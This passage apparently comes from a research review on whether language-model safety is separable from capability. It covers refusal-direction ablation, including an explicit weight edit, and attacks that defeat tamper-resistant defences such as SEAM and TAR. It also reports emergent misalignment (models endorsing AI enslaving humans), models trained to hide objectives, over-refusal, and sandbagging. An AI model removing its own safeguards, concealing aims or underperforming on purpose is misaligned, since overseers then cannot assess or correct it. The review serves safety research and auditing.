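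Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. In the aligned models, the harmful update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the alignment update. The method may partly explain this, since the mathematics and harmful updates started from the same weights and came from similar fine-tuning, while the alignment update came from the developer's own training. But that does not explain why the safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update in models that the researchers had trained for safety themselves.

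They then compared activations on 5,000 mathematics prompts with activations on two equally large sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues take this as evidence that safety is not linearly separable, but overlap cannot establish that. If harmful and harmless prompts both produce activity along the same 100 directions, but harmful prompts always score higher along one of them, the overlap is 1, yet a threshold on that direction separates the prompts perfectly. Their result is therefore compatible with a successful linear probe and with a refusal direction.

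The amount of overlap also depends on the training method. The method in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* improved safety while avoiding the directions that general tasks use, and Mou and colleagues found much less overlap with LoRA than with full training. Entanglement in existing models therefore doesn't show that safety training has to produce it.

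### Small groups of neurons

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) proposes that a model able to fulfil a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge, so safety training only has to teach it when to refuse and how to phrase the refusal. A small part of the network might be enough for that, which is the starting point of the case for a compact safety mechanism.

To test this, they estimated how much each neuron or channel contributed on safety prompts and on general ones. They sorted these units into four groups: units that mattered mainly for safety, mainly for general ability, or for both, and units that seemed redundant. They then deleted some of the groups. The table gives scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in percent.

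| Units deleted | Share of all units | General ability | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.2 | 15.5 |
| Mainly safety | 1.4 | 57.6 | 86.5 |
| Mainly general ability | 6.8 | 44.4 | 20.0 |
| Redundant | 6.6 | 60.8 | 12.5 |

The safety group had a far larger effect on refusals than expected for its size. It also contributed to general ability, since deleting it lowered general ability by 3.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a redundant group almost five times as large. About 85% of the units belonged to the group that served both safety and general ability. The experiment therefore supports both a compact safety mechanism and widespread sharing of units between the two functions.

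Li and Kim next froze the safety units during fine-tuning, along with the most important 6% of the shared units, together about 6% of the model. This reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%, compared with 7.2% when those units were frozen. Even with all the shared units frozen, the rate was 4.5%. On Llama-3, where they froze units only in the first 12 layers, the rate rose from 3% to 19.4% with freezing and to 23% without it. If the frozen units contained the whole safeguard, training the others should have done much less harm.

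Their other proposal is to train alignment into a pretrained model's redundant units, which make up at least 20% of the model, without an alignment tax. The experiment tested general instruction training, not safety training. Updating only the redundant units of Llama-7B gave a higher score than full training on school mathematics (13.4% compared with 8.8%) but a lower score on general knowledge (33.7% compared with 37.8%). The result makes it plausible that redundant units could hold a safeguard, but the experiment didn't test this.

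Li and Kim also report that alignment converts many units from general ability to shared use. That count is hard to interpret because they had no safety category for the model before alignment. A unit that already helped recognise harmful text would have counted as general before alignment and as shared afterwards, even if its role had not changed.

### The same neurons in different patterns

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, suggest how safety behaviour can be distinct even when neurons are shared. They compared models before and after safety training and ranked neurons by how much their activations had changed. They then copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons from the safety-trained model into the earlier one as it wrote each word. This reproduced more than 90% of the safety that training had added, although those neurons made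 up only 3% to 6% of the total in the three models tested. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons had no effect.

About 15,000 neurons ranked highly for both safety and helpfulness. A safety-trained Llama-2 scored 9.3 higher on helpfulness and 9.7 higher on harmfulness when the researchers replaced its activations for these neurons with those from a helpfulness-trained version. The reverse swap made the helpfulness-trained model safer but less helpful. On this evidence, the alignment tax arises because the two goals need different activity from the same neurons. Neurons that mattered for reasoning overlapped much less with those for safety, so how entangled safety appears depends on which ability it is compared with.

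The copied activations came from running the whole safety-trained model, so they included the results of computation elsewhere in the network. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that a twentieth of the network can produce safe behaviour alone. The safety training was also restricted to changing the strength of each neuron's activity, and Chen and colleagues do not know whether full training would produce the same pattern.

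### One refusal direction or several

The best-known evidence for a compact refusal mechanism comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that suppressing one direction in a model's activations made it answer harmful requests, while strengthening that direction made it refuse harmless ones. Suppressing it had little effect on most capability tests. Later studies have complicated this result but not overturned it.

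In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared correct refusals with over-refusals. A model over-refuses when it declines a legitimate task, such as classifying the sentiment of a violent sentence, because the text resembles a harmful request. They calculated a separate refusal direction for each kind of task. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best single direction captured 79.7% of the set of directions for harmful requests, but only 46.9% of the set for over-refusals.

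Removing one general refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%, so it removed a larger share of the correct refusals than of the mistaken ones. An intervention that took account of the task eliminated over-refusals but still cut correct refusals from 65% to 30%. Correcting over-refusal may therefore also weaken the safeguard.

The contrast between the two kinds of refusal is less clear in other models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best single direction captured 78.9% of the harmful-request set and 74.6% of the over-refusal set. On Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 73.5% and 67.3%. The main Llama comparison was also small, with 75 correct refusals and 48 over-refusals.

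In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusing to help with crimes, declining to give professional advice and saying that a question is incomplete. The angles between these directions were typically about 53 to 66 degrees (cosines of 0.4 to 0.6). Yet strengthening almost any of them made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal; for example, one direction made the model cite the law or safety, and another made it point out that it isn't human.

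A shared component can explain how different directions have the same effect. Suppose *c* represents refusing in general, while *s*₁ and *s*₂ represent two styles of refusal, and all three are perpendicular and of length 1. The two refusal directions might be:

(*c* + *s*₁)/√2 and (*c* + *s*₂)/√2

Their cosine is 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart, but moving along either one adds the same amount of *c*.

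Joad and colleagues found support for such a structure using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many rarely active features. A small core of features appeared across the refusal categories, and a larger number appeared in only one or a few. Directions derived from a single category were mostly poor at removing refusals across all the categories. On Gemma-2-9B, none of them eliminated more than about 14% of the refusals, while a direction based on all 11 categories eliminated 81%.

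Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal, and several directions that act independently of each other. They also showed that two directions can be perpendicular without being independent. Later layers combine activations non-linearly, so suppressing one direction can change the effect of another. So a 90-degree angle between safety and capability, which Young's theory treats as complete separation, does not guarantee that intervening on one will leave the other unchanged.

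Their results also show that suppressing an imprecisely chosen direction can make refusal and truthfulness look more entangled than they are. Suppressing the usual refusal direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a truthfulness test from 61.1 to 52.8, while suppressing a more precisely chosen one lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the more precise direction reduced the loss by 40% on average.

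### How the findings fit together

Weight updates for safety and capability can be entangled even when a single activation direction controls refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever *w* · *a* exceeds a threshold, where *a* is its activation vector and *w* is the refusal direction. Every earlier layer helps produce *a*. Training on mathematics changes those layers, and unless the resulting shift in *a* is exactly perpendicular to *w*, it also changes which requests the model refuses. In this example, no weights serve only safety, but someone who can edit the activations needs to alter only one direction to control refusal.

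Guo and colleagues found something similar in models that stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. They decoded the activations after each layer into the words the model would favour. Refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, as in the safe model, but compliance words gained more. Starting one model's answers with "I'm sorry" cut its rate of harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the model had kept much of what it needed to refuse.

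In the same study, copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems about where in the model this preference arises. The final layer's activations almost directly determine the next word, so copying them should restore the preference wherever it arises.

The same fine-tuning harmed capability more than the science scores alone suggested. Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and Qwen's from 74.3% to 69.7%.

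These measurements also differ in what they can prove. A correlation or a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information detected, and it may reflect something other than harm. Maskey and colleagues trained a probe that distinguished correct refusals from over-refusals almost perfectly in the first layer, but they suspect it picked up differences in wording between the datasets.

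Deleting a component is a stronger test. If the model stops refusing but keeps its other abilities, refusal is separable in that model, at least for the requests and abilities tested. Other results are ambiguous. If the model still refuses, another part of it may have taken over, and if it loses other abilities too, the deletion may have been too crude.

A successful separation is more conclusive than a failed one, because proving that no intervention could isolate safety would require ruling out every alternative. Ponkshe and colleagues show only that the directions they tried do not isolate it, which is a useful warning for defences built on those directions.

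### Emergent misalignment

Most of these studies treat safety as the refusal of harmful requests. That definition leaves out a lot, including emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. Emergent misalignment is also an example of one function affecting another without anyone designing the connection.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and described it in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave violent advice to someone with marital problems. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate after fine-tuning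 was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. Refusal and broader alignment can therefore fail separately. An auditor who tested only refusals could miss a model that gives dangerous advice unprompted, and a design that tied refusals to capability might not prevent such advice.

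As a further control, Betley and colleagues trained models on the same flawed code but had users explicitly ask for it, for example for teaching purposes. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. In the models that did, the apparent intention behind the answers seems to have generalized.

This coupling links one kind of harmful behaviour to others rather than to useful abilities, which is not what a defender wants. A small amount of bad data can therefore do wider damage while the model still performs the task it was trained on. The coupling could help an auditor, since narrow tampering might leave signs in answers to unrelated questions, but only if the audit includes them.

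Later work suggests that the connection exists before the harmful fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. Fine-tuning also shifted activations on the training prompts and the test questions within overlapping subspaces. None of the learning schedules the researchers tried clearly reduced the broader misalignment while teaching the narrow task equally well. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the effect to particular attention heads in models trained on different harmful data. Activations from one model could partly replace those from another at three shared locations.

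*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of activation directions, already present in the original model, that four unrelated kinds of harmful data share. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Together, these results are stronger evidence that the directions cause misalignment than overlap alone.

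When the researchers removed the same directions from the weight gradients instead, misalignment stayed at 26.6%. This is the clearest reason not to treat results about weights and activations as interchangeable. Ponkshe and colleagues could not isolate harm by filtering weight changes, but intervening on activations might have worked in the same models.

Researchers still dispute why narrow data has such broad effects, and the measured size of the effect depends partly on how they score it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which different judges or cut-offs produced substantially different misalignment rates for the same answers. The usual score also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability. A model that gives terrible medical advice may have become malicious in some sense, or just worse at medicine. To tell these apart, the paper's benchmark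 compares each model with one trained on similar but harmless data, and measures capability, coherence and refusal alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour.

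## Recovery tests of whether a suppressed separation returns

If researchers can't find a separate safety mechanism in a model, the model may not have one, or their method may have missed it. Recovery tests help tell these cases apart. Researchers start with a network in which training has suppressed something, such as a distinction between two groups or knowledge of a subject. They then train a new classifier on the network's activations, or briefly retrain the network, and see whether the suppressed distinction or knowledge comes back.

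If the suppressed separation returns quickly in a recovery test, the earlier training had only hidden it. If it doesn't, the researchers know only that the recovery methods they tried did not work.

### Attributes hidden from an adversary

In an early example from fairness research, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to make a simple prediction from tweets, such as whether the mood was positive or negative. At the same time, they trained a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the network's activations, and they rewarded the network for making the adversary fail. A developer who penalised a language model whenever a probe detected harmful requests would be using the same approach.

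The data were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time, and the adversary ended up doing no better. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on its activations. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy, in percent, and the network's performance on its main task.

| Main task | Hidden attribute | Recovered, no adversary | Recovered, with adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
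|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

The adversary's failure was misleading, probably because the network kept changing in response to it, whereas the new classifier was trained on a network that no longer changed. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, gave the adversary more weight, and used several at once, but none of these changes hid the attributes completely. Five adversaries cut the recovery of race in the mood task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task.

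A year later, a team that included Elazar found that part of this result did not generalize. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) tested the gender and age classifiers on writers who were not in the training data. Accuracy fell to about 53.5% for both attributes, and it was mostly close to 50% on tweets, blogs and reviews from other collections. Classifiers trained on networks that had been trained without an adversary also did badly on the other collections. They had mostly learned patterns specific to one set of tweets.

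Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, so their work does not overturn that result. But a recovered signal is good evidence of concealment only if it also appears in data from a new source. The same applies when an auditor trains a probe to look for a hidden safety mechanism.

### Debiased word vectors

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested two methods for removing gender stereotypes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems. One method finds the direction that separates "he" from "she" and removes it from the vector of every word that is not explicitly about gender. The other trains the vectors to concentrate gender in their last coordinate, which users can drop, much as gradient routing confines a subject to chosen neurons. Both methods had greatly reduced the standard measure of bias without hurting performance on standard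 tasks.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before debiasing and grouped their debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of words with the first debiasing method and 85.6% with the second. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original associations from the vectors, then tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9% with the first method and 96.5% with the second, compared with more than 98% before debiasing.

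The methods moved words relative to "he" and "she" but left most words in the same position relative to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to female words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Removing the remaining gender signal would mean changing these similarities, which account for much of the usefulness of word vectors. In that sense gender was entangled with the vectors' ability to represent meaning, yet developers could still delete the main gender direction with almost no loss of performance. A refusal direction could be just as easy to delete from a model whose knowledge of harm is spread widely.

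### Relearning suppressed knowledge

Language-model researchers test recovery more often by retraining the model than by training new classifiers, because retraining is closer to what an attacker would do. Rosati and colleagues, who proved the limit on methods that slow training, also measured how quickly models relearned suppressed knowledge. They retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and counted the steps until accuracy passed 60% on four-option multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, where guessing would score about 25%.

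The table shows results for two unlearning methods (ELM and RMU), TAR, and a model from a different family whose developers filtered its training data. The learning rate sets the size of each training step.

| Version | Starting accuracy | Steps to pass 60%, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Steps to pass 60%, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 48% | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 30 | 23 |
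| TAR | 29% | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | 41% | Not reached (48% after 510 steps) | 126 |

At the lower rate, ELM, RMU and TAR finished with accuracies of 62% to 64%. Because the count stopped once a model passed 60%, these similar scores do not show that the models had recovered equally well. The step counts are averages over three runs, apparently checked every ten steps, so a difference of a few steps means little. ELM had cut accuracy from 48% to 20%, but it required almost no extra training from an attacker.

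A failed recovery attempt can mislead. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, TAR's accuracy was still only 31% after 510 steps, so someone who tested only that rate could have concluded that TAR had removed the knowledge.

Fast relearning doesn't prove that knowledge was hidden either. The model with no safeguard gained about 15 points in 20 steps, so some of the improvement in every version may come from learning how to handle this kind of question. To show that knowledge was hidden, researchers need to compare the retrained model with one that never had it.

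### Knowledge the model never learned

For this comparison, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text. A gentler filter passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the models' general abilities did not noticeably suffer.

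O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text.

They also retrained both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The models protected by circuit breaking quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models did not improve. This is unusually clear evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, because the articles could hardly have taught the models the answers.

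The filtered model did worse in Rosati and colleagues' test, passing 60% after about 126 steps at the higher learning rate. Its apparent resistance at the lower rate may be partly due to the model family, since they note that even the unfiltered version barely learns at rates below 10⁻⁵.

Differences between the test questions may explain part of the disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. If Rosati and colleagues kept those questions, their retrained model may have learned shortcuts as well as biology.

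Even so, the filtered model took longer to recover than any other in the table, though the exact ratio is unreliable because its design was different. Shilov and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using models of the same design. Their model treated with RMU needed only about a seventh as much biology text to recover as a strictly filtered one.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt contained the relevant information. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both supplied the information and retrained the model. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. Filtering therefore cannot replace the refusal mechanism that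 entanglement is meant to protect.

### Outside tests of self-destructive defences

Developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while Casper and colleagues give the limit in outside tests as several hundred training steps. These figures are closer than they look because each step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples would take 625 steps.

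Results for defences meant to ruin a model during harmful training, such as SDD and SEAM, also depend on who ran the test. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt SDD using its developers' default settings. After malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with SDD each had an average harmfulness score within 0.04 of the same model's score without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They tried 40 settings for each attack and, as in their main tests, counted only results that largely preserved general knowledge. This is a suitable test for a self-destructive defence because a real attacker can also keep trying different settings. Some settings avoided the damage, so SDD evidently did not tie harmful training closely enough to a loss of ability.

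Hossain and colleagues also tried much weaker attacks, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the weak attack was 0.56 with a defence called Booster at its default settings. Tuning Booster's settings to withstand that attack cut the score to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the score still reached at least 0.82 with every version of Booster and TAR in this experiment. Defences like these may therefore be more useful against accidental damage than against a determined attacker.

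Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested SEAM in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. After harmful fine-tuning, a Llama-3.1-8B model protected by SEAM gave harmful answers to 73.4% of requests, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model and 50.4% for one protected by TAR. The SEAM model had probably not collapsed, since gibberish would presumably not have counted as harmful, but Kuo et al. do not report its general ability after this attack.

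SEAM's developers found that the same base model did collapse under strong attacks. Kuo and colleagues trained their own version of SEAM on different data and for four times as many steps, which may have weakened the coupling. Their result shows that SEAM's protection doesn't carry over reliably to a new implementation, but it doesn't show that the original version would have failed the same test.

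Kuo and colleagues also removed the refusal direction without any fine-tuning. The SEAM model's rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 73% on one set of requests, from 0% to 96% on another and from 1% to 93% on a third. A request counted as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit succeeded. With a single variant chosen in advance, the rates were 58%, 84% and 8%.

A single edit of this kind lowered the SEAM model's general knowledge score only from 63.0% to 61.5%. The undefended model's score fell almost as much, from 68.0% to 67.0%. An attacker could therefore get a model that was both compliant and capable, at least for many requests. SEAM had hidden the separation between safety and capability from attackers who use fine-tuning, but had not removed it. Wang and colleagues had already found that SEAM did not protect Llama-2 from this kind of edit.

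The same experiment provides an outside measurement of how much these defences reduce performance before any attack. SEAM lowered the general knowledge score from 68.0% to 63.0%, and TAR lowered it to 47.4%. The TAR result supports Hossain and colleagues' finding of a large loss. Kuo and colleagues' figures for how well TAR resists the deletion are less reliable, because the paper gives its rate of harmful answers on one set of requests as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

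The researchers then trained the undefended model to stay safe when its refusal direction was missing. Attacks that deleted this direction then succeeded 65% of the time, down from 99%, but harmful fine-tuning remained as effective as before.

The remaining outside evidence comes from *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a rival defence and tests several others, including SEAM and CTRAP, against attackers who use reinforcement learning. Those defences lost all their protection within 50 training steps, while TokenBuncher's held. TokenBuncher's developers had an interest in that result, and SEAM and CTRAP were not designed for this kind of attack. No one outside the development teams appears to have published a test of TokenBuncher, or of CTRAP against ordinary harmful fine-tuning.

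*Self-Destructive Language Model* (Wang et al., 2025) tests SEAM against several attacks designed with it in mind, but leaves to future research attacks that train for a particular harmful task while preserving the model's general abilities. Entanglement is supposed to make such attacks impossible, so a defence's central claim remains untested until the defence has faced one.

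## Evidence from audits and model releases

Auditors practise on models in which other researchers have planted faults, and some developers test what their models could do without refusals. Nobody deliberately entangled safety with capability in these models. The results show which auditing methods depend on the two being separable, but give only indirect evidence of how entanglement would affect those methods.

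### Finding a hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and other teams try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the hidden aim.

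People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and a tool for searching the model's training data were key to finding the objective. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so their success rates may be lower on other models.

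Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half the versions on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two kinds of training to make each version less likely to disclose it.

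An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right with different tools.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Choosing how the model's answer begins | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
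| Making the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools require no access to the model's internals. They performed best when a second AI model supplied a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the three tools did no better than chat.

Tools that use the model's internals helped most with the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. In one easy case, the agent discovered a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 with each of two text-based tools.

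This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that interpretability was key, but the tests differed. Anthropic's agents investigated one model and could search its training data, which none of the AuditBench tools allowed. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. For example, a sparse autoencoder picked up features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. The researchers expect more capable agents to make better use of such tools.

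Entanglement might therefore do little harm to this kind of search, since the most successful tools don't require a separate mechanism. But naming a behaviour is easier than finding the mechanism that produces it. An agent could win the game without learning which weights or activation directions were responsible, and an auditor would still have to find them to test or repair the mechanism.

The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect from the model's internal representations. Sheshadri and colleagues installed each one with LoRA, and they cite evidence that such narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of those representations. They acknowledge that behaviours which emerge more diffusely could be harder to audit.

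The benchmark comes close to a matched comparison because it contains four versions of each behaviour in the same base model. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest, so training can greatly affect auditability. But the versions differ in how they learned the behaviour and how they learned to conceal it, and none was trained to tie the behaviour to general ability. Adding a version with SEAM's coupling term would test entanglement directly. For now, the loss of auditability from entanglement is inferred from how the tools work rather than measured in these experiments.

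### Measuring ability without refusals

An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs to see it answer questions that it normally refuses. In Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the research organisation FAR.AI provides software for this. The toolkit removes a model's refusals and compares it with the original, using this estimate:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

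Accuracy is the model's score on multiple-choice questions related to weapons or hacking, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it answers. The safety gap is the difference between the two versions' results.

The toolkit removes refusals in two ways. One is to fine-tune the model, for example on 51 harmful requests with helpful answers. The other, refusal ablation, involves no training. It finds the refusal direction *r* and changes each weight matrix *W* that writes to the model's main stream of activations:

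*W*′ = *W* − (*r r*ᵀ / |*r*|²) *W*

The subtracted part is everything the matrix would write along *r*, so the edited model can no longer produce activity in that direction.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, although the 70-billion-parameter model complied more often. Removing refusals raised compliance to as much as 95% and hardly changed accuracy. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest.

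The gap therefore widened as models grew. At 95% compliance, raising accuracy from 55% to 85% raises effective capability from 0.52 to 0.81. At 5% compliance, effective capability rises only from 0.03 to 0.04, so a test with the refusals in place would barely register the difference. Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern.

Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal ablation left quality almost unchanged, though the researchers could not run it on the largest model. The multiple-choice scores did not reveal the damage from fine-tuning, so an auditor who relied on fine-tuning and multiple-choice questions could think that a model had kept its full abilities when it had become noticeably worse at writing answers.

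The estimate is crude. It does not correct for guessing, so a model that guessed on every four-option question would still score about 0.25. The questions are also mostly harmless, and a model might do worse on the dangerous requests they stand in for. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test models with tamper-resistant safeguards.

### Why the result is a lower limit

Any test of this kind gives a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because someone might find a better way to remove the refusals. With a separable safeguard, the auditor can check roughly how far the test underestimates this. If a model answers 80% of knowledge questions correctly both before and after the refusals are removed, the removal has probably done little damage to its abilities.

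Entanglement would take away that check. Suppose an auditor removes the refusals from an entangled model, which raises compliance to 95% but cuts accuracy from 80% to 40%. The auditor's estimate of effective capability is then 0.38. An attacker who found a way to keep the original accuracy would get 0.76, twice that figure. The auditor could not tell from the damaged model whether such a method existed, so the low score could reflect either good protection or a poor test.

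The toolkit partly avoids this problem. Its accuracy test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D and scores the most likely letter as its answer, even when the model would have refused in words. An auditor could therefore measure an entangled model's knowledge without changing its safeguard. This does not work for longer tasks, such as planning an experiment, where the model has to write the answer.

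OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how much capability refusals can conceal. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI staff played the part of a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On a free-response test about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, while a version with further training in biology beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

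For that further training, Wallace and colleagues gave the model a web browser, specialist biology data and laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors. They trained a separate version on 264 hacking challenges. The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. Hacking ability hardly improved, partly because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks.

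OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the "High" risk level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the model because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. These limits would apply to any model. If removing refusals had also damaged gpt-oss, the biology training would have started from a weaker model, and a reassuring comparison with o3 would have been much harder to interpret.

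A developer could get around the problem by training a second model without the entanglement. That model would have to match the released one in every other respect, which could require another full training run if the developer had built in the entanglement from the start. Comparing less closely matched models leaves doubts. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini to see whether halving the amount of biology text in several training datasets had reduced biological ability. The two did about equally well after the same training against refusals, but other differences between them could have masked an effect.

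*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that AI companies should report safety tests from both before and after they add safeguards. A company that added entanglement at the end of training could do this, but if the model had learned safety and capability together from the beginning, the company would have no version without safeguards to test.

### Testing the mechanism by altering it

An edit is informative only if it affects little else, and refusal ablation has this requirement built in. The toolkit tries directions from different layers and chooses the one whose removal reduces refusals most without changing how the model responds to harmless prompts. No direction would meet that condition in a thoroughly entangled model. SEAM is far from thoroughly entangled, since Kuo and colleagues deleted its refusal direction with little loss of general knowledge.

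The poor results from honesty steering in AuditBench show how an alteration can fail when it is not specific enough. Sheshadri and colleagues pushed the model's activations along a direction calculated from honest and dishonest answers. The model then often admitted to misalignment that it did not have. The agent followed these false leads and found the real behaviour less often than it did with chat alone.

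Shared parts would make this sort of error more likely. In the earlier example, an edit that produced 95% compliance and 40% accuracy raised the effective dangerous capability to 0.38. It removed nearly all the refusals but also half the accuracy. An edit that produced 50% compliance and 76% accuracy would give the same result, though it would remove about half the refusals and leave the model's knowledge almost intact. Measuring compliance and accuracy separately distinguishes the two cases, but the edit may still have been too crude.

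A model may also score low because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test of its abilities. If an auditor altered an entangled model and its score fell, the auditor would have to consider sandbagging as well as damage.

### Repairing a fault and checking again

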